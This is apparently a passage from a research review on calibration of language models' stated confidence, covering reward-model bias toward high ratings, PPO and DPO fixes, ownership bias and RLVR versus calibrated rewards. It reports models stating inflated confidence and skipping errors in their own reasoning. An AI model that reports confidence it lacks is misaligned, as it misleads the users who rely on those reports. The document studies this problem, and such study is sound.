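The researchers then ran PPO themselves on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They write that standard PPO worsened calibration compared with SFT, but their figures for Llama don't fully support this. When Llama answered without reasoning first, PPO lowered its ECE on four of the six datasets.

Confidence probably rose. The sum of ECE and accuracy, which equals mean confidence if a model is overconfident throughout, rose on all six datasets for both models, by up to 1.8 points. On four datasets, Llama's accuracy rose by more than the sum did, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Both SFT models were already very confident, with sums of at least 87%. On grade-school maths problems that it had to answer immediately, the Llama SFT model was right 12% of the time but about 98% confident.

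### How reward models score a confidence rating

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage high confidence ratings, using RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They added a request for a confidence rating to each prompt, then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) rating to the responses.

The reward models compared two copies of the better response in a pair that differed only in their confidence rating, and they preferred the copy with the high rating. They also preferred the high rating on two copies of the worse response, where a low rating would have been more appropriate. When the better response had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the reward models preferred the worse response much more often than they did without ratings. This is only a rough test of right against wrong answers, because the responses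 in a pair can differ in tone and length as well as correctness.

Even a small bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose a reward model scores "Confidence: 10" 0.1 higher than "Confidence: 7", whether the answer is right or wrong. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of the model writing 10 instead of 7 by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. Leng and colleagues began training Mistral with $\beta=0.05$, which gives a factor of about 7, and Llama with $\beta=0.01$, which gives a factor of about 22,000.

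Their standard PPO runs didn't apply this bonus directly, because none of the training prompts included a request for a rating. In another run, they added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama's ECE was then higher than with standard PPO on five of the six datasets. On all six, its accuracy and ECE summed to between 98.8% and 100% and its AUROC was close to 0.5, so Llama gave nearly every answer the highest rating. This is the best evidence in the study that the reward model's bias can cause overconfidence. The effect on Mistral was much smaller, perhaps because its training used a higher $\beta$ and a lower learning rate.

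### Two ways to correct the reward

The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers collected pairs of responses from 12 public datasets, keeping pairs with a clear difference in quality where the datasets gave scores. They made a copy of each response with a high rating and another with a low one, then fine-tuned an existing reward model to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w,\text{high})-r_\phi(x,y_w,\text{low})\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_l,\text{low})-r_\phi(x,y_l,\text{high})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

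The first term rewards high confidence on the preferred response $y_w$, and the second rewards low confidence on the rejected response $y_l$. PPO then runs as usual with the new reward model. A quarter of the single-turn prompts include a request for a rating.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the rating from a response before the reward model scores it, which gives an unbiased reward $\hat r$. It also keeps a running average $\Delta$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

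$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$, which sets the strength of the adjustment, is 2. If a response scores 1 above the average, a rating of 10 adds 1 to its reward and a rating of 0 subtracts 1. If it scores 1 below the average, the signs are reversed.

Neither method requires correct answers, so both are easy to apply to ordinary chat data. But neither directly rewards a model for stating 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. In PPO-C, the adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best rating is always 10 if the model's expected reward is above average and 0 if it is below. Scoring-rule rewards, covered in a later section, avoid this problem.

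The table gives results for Llama-3-8B when it answered without reasoning first (all figures are percentages):

| Dataset | ECE: standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | Accuracy: standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| SciQ | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
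| TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 44.6 |
| Counting objects | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Professional exams | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 |

PPO-M lowered the ECE by 2 to 5 points and PPO-C by 4 to 13, with small changes in accuracy. With Mistral, both methods also beat standard PPO on all six datasets, and PPO-M usually did better than PPO-C.

The remaining calibration errors are large, and the repairs seem to work mainly by lowering confidence in general. The PPO-C version of Llama answered 77% of the questions correctly on CommonsenseQA but only 45% on TruthfulQA. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 82% on the first and 79% on the second. AUROC rose on some datasets and fell on others, so the confidence ratings did not become consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

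PPO-M and PPO-C had little effect on open-ended chat compared with standard PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, Llama scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 with standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, the scores were 10.0, 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, in the same order. Raising the strength of PPO-C's adjustment from $w=0.5$ to $w=2$ improved calibration but slightly lowered both chat scores. Combining the two methods worked no better than using one.

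### Extension to DPO

Leng and colleagues also scored responses with the reward implicit in the DPO loss, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, using the DPO version of Tulu-2, and found the same preference for high ratings. They then added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the DPO loss and trained existing DPO models further. Because more training could change calibration by itself, they also ran ordinary DPO on the same pairs without ratings. The ECEs for immediate answers, in percent, were:

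| Dataset | Mistral: original DPO | More DPO | With confidence terms | Llama: original DPO | More DPO | With confidence terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 87.0 | 80.6 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 56.6 |
| SciQ | 8.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.7 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 21.2 | 10.4 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 40.2 |
| Counting objects | 51.5 | 43.4 | 39.6 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 46.6 |
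| Professional exams | 43.2 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 35.3 |

The fix therefore also works with DPO, where its effect was often larger than with PPO. Further DPO training alone explains part of Mistral's improvement but very little of Llama's. The confidence terms also raised the AUROC above the original DPO model's on all six datasets for both models, so the ratings became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones as well as lower.

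When Llama reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from the original DPO model's 57.7% to 52.8% on grade-school maths and from 64.8% to 56.7% on counting objects.

### Do human raters prefer confident answers?

A reward model's bias towards confident answers doesn't prove that raters prefer them. They might, but the reward model could also have learned to favour confidence because confident responses are more often correct, as noted earlier. Or the test inputs could be so unlike the training data that the reward model's scores don't reflect anyone's judgement.

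This last explanation may apply to the tests with numerical ratings. Leng and colleagues point out that reward models' training data generally doesn't include requests for confidence ratings or responses that contain them. The bias was also weaker when they attached ratings without asking for them in the prompt, so the unusual prompt probably accounts for some of the bias.

Reward models also penalise hedges in ordinary language. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

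Much of this bias seems to lie along a single direction in a reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues computed the difference between each reward model's average final-layer activations for hedged and for direct answers, then removed the component along that direction. Afterwards, each model preferred direct answers on the questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had not. The correction didn't significantly lower accuracy on a general test of reward models.

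In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons by human raters that are used to train reward models. They found a bias against expressions of uncertainty rather than a preference for strong certainty, and the reward model they tested scored plain statements highest. Raters may have had good reason to reject some of the hedged responses, though. When the researchers asked nine chat models to express their certainty on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers expressing certainty 53%.

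An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. The researchers instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with those that experts found. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in unassertive responses than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer. However, the instruction to be less assertive also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so tone was not the only difference between the responses.

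This evidence makes it likely that raters contribute to the bias by penalising hedges and trusting assertive text too much, but it doesn't establish how much of the preference for a rating of 9 over a rating of 2 comes from them. Raters' choices may also be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, although their data concerned harmfulness, not confidence. Researchers could test the raters' contribution directly by showing them the same answer with and without a hedge, training a reward model on their choices, and comparing the size of the raters' bias with the model's.

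If raters prefer plain statements, models can learn to mislead users even when raters don't reward expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a model's answer. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

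### Confidence and the reasons models give

An August 2026 study compared verbalised confidence with token-level confidence before and after tuning. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on ARC-Easy (school science questions), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Each arrow runs from the base model to the tuned one (all figures are percentages):

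| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Mean verbalised confidence | Token-level ECE | Verbalised ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
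| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

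Tuning raised verbalised confidence in all nine rows, but the ECE of that confidence fell in six of them. The base models mostly stated confidence below their accuracy, perhaps because they had never learned to state it on request, so a rise could bring the two closer. On ARC-Easy, Llama went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident.

Token-level confidence got worse in every row, but it was still at least as well calibrated as verbalised confidence after tuning. This is the opposite of what Tian and colleagues usually found. The later study used smaller models, multiple-choice questions and actual token probabilities instead of ten samples. It also asked for the confidence in a separate step, as in the prompt that worked poorly with GPT-3.5. (A model's confidence can also depend on whether the conversation presents the answer as its own, which the next section examines.)

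Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether more confident models give less varied reasons for their answers. They sampled five explanations per question and measured how much the wording of each overlapped with the others. The tuned models' explanations were more alike on all three datasets. On CommonsenseQA, this held even when they compared only explanations of equal length on questions where both versions chose the same answer. Variety within explanations, measured by the share of distinct word pairs, fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three.

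Neither measure of variety tracked calibration consistently. Explanations became less varied by both measures for Qwen on ARC-Easy and for Llama on MMLU, but verbalised ECE improved by 12.5 points for Qwen and worsened by 7 points for Llama. The measures count shared words rather than shared meaning, so they can't show whether the models were repeating the same argument. Even so, a tuned model asked to explain an answer five times is likely to use similar wording, and the repetition doesn't amount to five independent reasons to believe the answer.

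## The chat format and a model's confidence in its own answers

A chat model receives every conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Base models normally work without a template, so comparisons between a base model and its chat version usually vary both the weights and the layout. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these two changes, then used the template to test whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears as its own than in the same answer from the user.

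### Effects of tuning and of the template

The researchers took six open-weight models and measured token-level confidence on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once in its chat template. The ECEs, in percent, were:

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
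| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Tuning raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, so a drop in accuracy can't explain the worse calibration.

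The models behind these averages differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B had almost the same ECE before tuning, but afterwards Gemma's was about four times Llama's. The paper identifies post-training as the main source of miscalibration, which is true of the Qwen and Gemma models. But in the two Llama models, the template added about as much error as the tuning did (4.9 points from the template and 5.1 from tuning in the smaller model, and 2.9 and 2.2 in the larger).

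Part of the template's effect may come from its wording, because only the chat version tells the model to "answer the following" question. The experiment also doesn't separate the stages of post-training, so it can't settle the dispute over which stage causes the damage.

According to the paper, these errors cover all four options of each question, but the figures only make sense if they cover just the model's first choice. With its chat template, the tuned Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. The probabilities of the four letters add up to at most 1, so the squared error averaged over all four options is at most 0.25 for a question the model gets right and 0.5 for one it gets wrong. At 58% accuracy, that limits the Brier score to about 0.36. If only first choices are scored, we would expect about 0.416 from a model that is nearly certain of every answer and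 wrong on 42% of them.

### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

In the ownership test, the researchers wrote an answer such as "B" into the conversation and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. In one version, the answer stood in the model's own turn, and the question was about "your answer". In the other, it stood in the user's message, and the question was about "the answer". They did this for all four options of every question and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases. The table averages the six tuned models (in percentage points for the first column and percent for the rest):

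| Method | Extra confidence in own answer | ECE: own answer | ECE: user's answer | ECE: base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 9.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 60.8 | 42.9 | 39.3 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 50.1 | 24.0 | 34.0 |

Every model was more confident in its own answers with every method, by between 1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B, percentages) and 46 points (Qwen3 30B, phrases). Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right.

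In ordinary use, it is reasonable to treat an answer as more likely to be right because it appears in the model's own turn. Qwen3 30B picks the right option 83% of the time, while an option taken at random is right 25% of the time. But here the researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, including those it would not have picked, so three out of four were wrong. Appearing in the model's turn therefore no longer made an answer more likely to be right, and some of the extra calibration error comes from this design.

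### Answers the model had really given

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Without any new information, the model's token-level confidence in its first choice rose by an average of 21 points when it could see the choice and stayed almost the same when it could not.

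The model also switched answers less often when its first answer was visible. Averaged over several kinds of advice from a fictitious second model, it switched 13% of the time when the answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, the difference disappeared (33% and 31%). This supports the explanation that the model kept the visible answer because it was presented as its own, though the comparison measured how often the model switched, not its confidence.

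Simple copying can't explain the result. When the researchers replaced the model's answer to an easy question, which of two numbers is even, with the wrong one, the model changed it 75% of the time. A model can therefore reject a statement in its own turn when the error is obvious.

A chat model can be too confident after it has answered, but disagreement can lower its confidence too far. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 63%. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would. In this example, that would lower it to about 36%.

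The apparent source of a claim also affects whether models point out that it is wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they presented the same claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes made the model explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

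The comparison is imperfect because the external versions contain a second copy of the claim and the baseline doesn't. Models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the experiment measures how often they flag a mistake, not how confident they are. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models similarly failed to correct errors in their own output, and that inserting the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89% on average. The models could evidently find many of these errors but did not look for them.

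### Rating options the model would reject

Stated percentages had an ECE of 61% here, whereas Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than repeated sampling. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the models here rated all four options, while those in the 2023 study rated only the answer they put forward.

Suppose a model picks the right option on 75% of four-option questions and assigns 90% confidence to any answer that appears in its own turn. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points when scored on the answers it chose. The same model is overconfident by 65 points when scored on all four options, because only a quarter of them are right.

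The actual models behaved somewhat like this. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the model's own turn, and from about 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message. The model rated each option in a separate conversation, so it never had to divide its confidence among competing answers, whereas the four-guess prompt in the earlier study made a model consider its alternatives together.

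Scoring all options still usefully tests whether a model gives low confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong. A system that uses a model to judge candidate answers needs this ability. But the test is a poor guide to how far a user should trust the confidence a model states in an answer it has just given.

The comparison with token-level confidence is also uneven. After the usual rescaling, the probabilities of the four letters add up to 100%, so their average is always 25%, which matches the share of correct options, while stated ratings don't have to add up to any fixed total. If the token-level figures cover only first choices, as they seem to, the 22% and 61% also come from two different tests. Proskurina and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring both kinds of confidence on chosen answers, and their results also favoured token-level confidence.

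### Better judgement or a general drop in confidence

Moving a model's answer into the user's message improved calibration, but the models were so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence would have improved it. If the move lowers every rating by the same amount, it doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the move does more than that.

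Their Brier scores allow a partial check. Lowering every confidence by $s$ reduces the Brier score by

$$2sg-s^2,$$

where $g$ is the overconfidence gap over all the options. The gap can't exceed the ECE, so putting the ECE in place of $g$ gives the largest reduction that an equal drop could produce. Using each model's own figures and averaging over the six gives:

| Method | Actual reduction in Brier score | Largest reduction from an equal drop |
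|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Percentage | 0.195 | 0.191 |
| Phrase | 0.252 | 0.189 |

With percentages, an equal drop could account for nearly all of the improvement. With phrases, it could not do so for any of the six models. With P(True), the larger model in each of the three families improved by more than an equal drop could explain, but the smaller ones did not.

The additional improvement could mean that the models told right answers from wrong ones more accurately, or that their ratings moved closer together, which lowers the Brier score of an overconfident model without changing how it ranks the answers. One detail in the individual ratings favours the first explanation. The models gave a cluster of wrong options almost no confidence when the user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same options appeared as the models' own.

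A trivial strategy of rating every option at 25% would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875, without distinguishing between any two answers. For answers in the user's message, the average Brier scores were 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with phrases. Phrases therefore did slightly better than the trivial strategy, and the other two methods did worse.

Some individual models did much better, including Llama 3.1 70B with P(True), at 0.116. The best score was 0.060, for Qwen3 4B with phrases. That model chose the right letter 73% of the time, and if its ratings identified the right option no more often than that, its score couldn't be below 0.0675, a quarter of its error rate. So either the model judges answers better than it chooses them, or the figure is wrong.

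Evidence from computer code suggests that a model can also be worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when it wrote them itself. In one experiment in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in a user's message, but 0.89 to 0.92 when the model rated code it had just written.

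A study of models' internals shows how a lower ECE can come with a loss of useful information. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then state their confidence. When the researchers replaced a wrong answer in the model's turn with the right one, confidence did not reliably rise, and in some cases it fell sharply. From those cases they identified a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push stated confidence upwards. They weakened this effect by shifting the components' activations.

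On one set of questions, this shift cut the Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 57% to 6.3%, and a stronger shift cut it to 2.0%. But the stronger shift also worsened the Brier score, from 0.146 to 0.161, so the additional drop in ECE probably came from making the ratings less informative.

### Asking about the answer in a separate message

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from the ownership test. After the model answers, a developer starts a new conversation, puts the question and answer in the user's message, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires no retraining or labelled examples, and the percentage and phrase versions could work through an ordinary chat interface.

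They tested it on three further tasks, where the prompt contained one answer and no list of options, and on one proprietary model, GPT-5.2. The table shows how many points lower the ECE was when the answer came from the user:

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, six models | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| TruthfulQA, six models | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| MMLU without listed options, six models | 6.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
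| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

The first three rows are the best evidence that ownership bias is not just a by-product of making models rate options they would reject. But the benefit varied, and on grade-school maths it was at most 2 points for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, possibly because they made few errors to be overconfident about.

On the original MMLU test, the remedy brought the average ECE below the base models' with phrases and close to it with percentages, but with P(True) the average was still twice the base models'. All the tasks have clear right answers, so the results may not extend to advice or essays. The paper also doesn't compare the remedy with a simple correction fitted on labelled answers, such as subtracting a constant from every stated percentage. Lowering every percentage by the same amount could account for nearly all of the improvement with percentages, so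 a developer who has labelled answers might do just as well without the second conversation.

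## Rewarding correct answers and rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can use labelled answers to train a model, as well as to correct its stated confidence percentages after training. The simplest form of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

RLVR is a useful control because it involves no human preferences. Reward models tend to favour confident responses, perhaps because raters do, but a program that compares an answer with a key has no such bias. Any overconfidence that RLVR adds must therefore have another cause. A model may already be overconfident from earlier RLHF, so the cleanest test starts from a base model.

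### Why a reward for correctness favours certainty

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.7a+0.3(1-a)=0.3+0.4a.$$

The average reward rises in a straight line with $a$, so it is highest at $a=1$. A model that answers A 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and one that always answers A earns 0.70. The model that always answers A is 100% confident but right 70% of the time. Log loss on the same questions would be lowest at $a=0.7$, where the model is calibrated.

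As is now common, the three RLVR studies below omit the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes, so nothing in their objectives limits how certain the model becomes.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a different argument, that the best policy under RLVR puts all its probability on a single correct response. But the paper's appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, and certainty about a correct response isn't overconfidence. Overconfidence comes from questions on which the model can't reliably tell which response is correct.

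### Calibration before and after RLVR

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on either maths problems or a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and the ECE of verbalised confidence, both in percent. The RLCR columns show results for a method with a different reward, described below.

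| Training data and test | Accuracy: base | RLVR | RLCR | ECE: base | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 39.7 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.3 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| Maths, three maths datasets | 56.1 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Maths, five other datasets | 47.8 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 45 | 49 | 25 |

RLVR lowered the calibration error on the tasks the model was trained for and raised it on the others. On HotpotQA, accuracy and ECE add up to 93% for the base model and 100% for the RLVR model, which implies that the RLVR model reported near-certain confidence in almost every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ECE still fell because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the added confidence raised the ECE.

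This is good evidence that a model can become more overconfident without any human preferences in its training. However, the researchers asked the two models for confidence in different ways, which could explain part of the rise. The base model's prompt included the request from the start, whereas the researchers added it to the end of the RLVR model's finished answer.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same question. Their starting model was the released chat version, not a base model. These are averages over five sets of competition-style maths problems:

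| Version | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Token-level | 49.0 | 31.1 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token-level | 60.4 | 24.8 | 0.749 |
| Starting model | Verbalised | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Verbalised | 57.4 | 37.2 | 0.532 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) worsens overconfidence, yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all five datasets for both token-level and verbalised confidence. Its main evidence is "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token-level confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for verbalised confidence.

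The token-level figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. By the paper's formula, positive calibration error is part of the ECE and can't exceed it, but the reported positive calibration error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the paper reports that mean confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. With an accuracy of 42.5%, a mean confidence of 98% would require an ECE of at least 55%, but the reported ECE is 37%. The fall in AUROC doesn't depend on these figures and suggests that confidence became less informative.

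Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with SFT in a study carried out largely at Amazon. They used three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they trained on only 500 examples, from CommonsenseQA or from OpenAI's content-moderation set, and held back OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest to see whether the effects carried over. Confidence is the probability of the final token that gives the decision. The table averages the three models, in percent, and its last column belongs to a remedy discussed below:

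| Dataset | Accuracy: start | SFT | GRPO | ECE: start | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| XSTest | 79.8 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 |

GRPO's ECE was below the starting model's for every model and dataset in the table. The starting models were already close to 100% confident, and GRPO left them there while making them more accurate. The table therefore doesn't support the word "produces" in the abstract's claim that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models". The description in the body of the paper, that GRPO leaves the models overconfident, is more accurate. Xie, Liu and Yao's GRPO experiment had the same outcome, for the same reason.

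SFT lowered confidence, which again fits the log loss it minimises. But the GRPO models reason in writing before they decide, while SFT trained the models to give the decision directly. SFT's advantage could therefore come from its loss, from skipping the reasoning, or from both.

### The final token copies a decision already made

The second possibility matters because the starting models were already overconfident. To find the source of the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from these models. In between 95% and nearly 100% of the responses, the models gave the final decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

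They then swapped reasoning between items. Where a model had reasoned its way to "safe", for example, they replaced its reasoning with text that had led to "unsafe" for a different item, and asked for the decision again. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision was again almost certain. If the final token reflected the model's own judgement of the question, the conflict between the question and the swapped reasoning should have made the model less certain. The researchers conclude that, when producing this token, the model extracts the conclusion of the reasoning without assessing it.

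A short calculation shows where the uncertainty goes. The total probability of answer A is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(A\mid x,r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes A 70% of the time, after which the model gives A a probability of 99%, and otherwise concludes B, after which it gives A 1%. The overall probability of A is 69.6%, but the final token probabilities in a single response will show 99% for either A or B. Repeated sampling would recover the figure of about 70%, so confidence measured from sampled answers can still be informative when token-level confidence is not.

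Damani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged the token probabilities of the RLVR model's answers. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 36%, hardly better than the 37% for verbalised confidence. They too suggest that the model commits to an answer during its reasoning. The token probabilities were still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.50 for verbalised confidence. On maths, their AUROC was only 0.52. Free-text answers of several tokens may leave more room for uncertainty than a single letter or label.

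Yaldiz and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can't repair calibration because the model never produces a well-calibrated response to reinforce. That is true of these models, but more varied responses alone wouldn't have helped, since the reward is either 1 or 0 and a right answer gets a 1 at any level of confidence.

Their remedy changes the loss only at the decision token. If the decision is right, they train the token's probability towards 100%. If it is wrong, they train towards equal probabilities for all the options, which lowers confidence without favouring another option. They still train the reasoning with the ordinary GRPO reward. This lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons with plain GRPO and kept average accuracy on each dataset within 1.5 points.

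Even with ideal training, this target would leave some overconfidence. If decisions of a certain kind are right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the loss is lowest when the confidence is

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}.$$

With two labels and $p=0.8$, that is 90%. On the moderation set, where the models were right 89% of the time, the remaining gap would be about 5.6 points, a large part of the 7.6% the researchers measured.

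### A reward for honest confidence

Instead of adjusting a token's probability, Damani and colleagues train the model to state its confidence and make the reward depend on that number. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After its reasoning, the model gives an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

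$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]-\bigl(q-\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2$$

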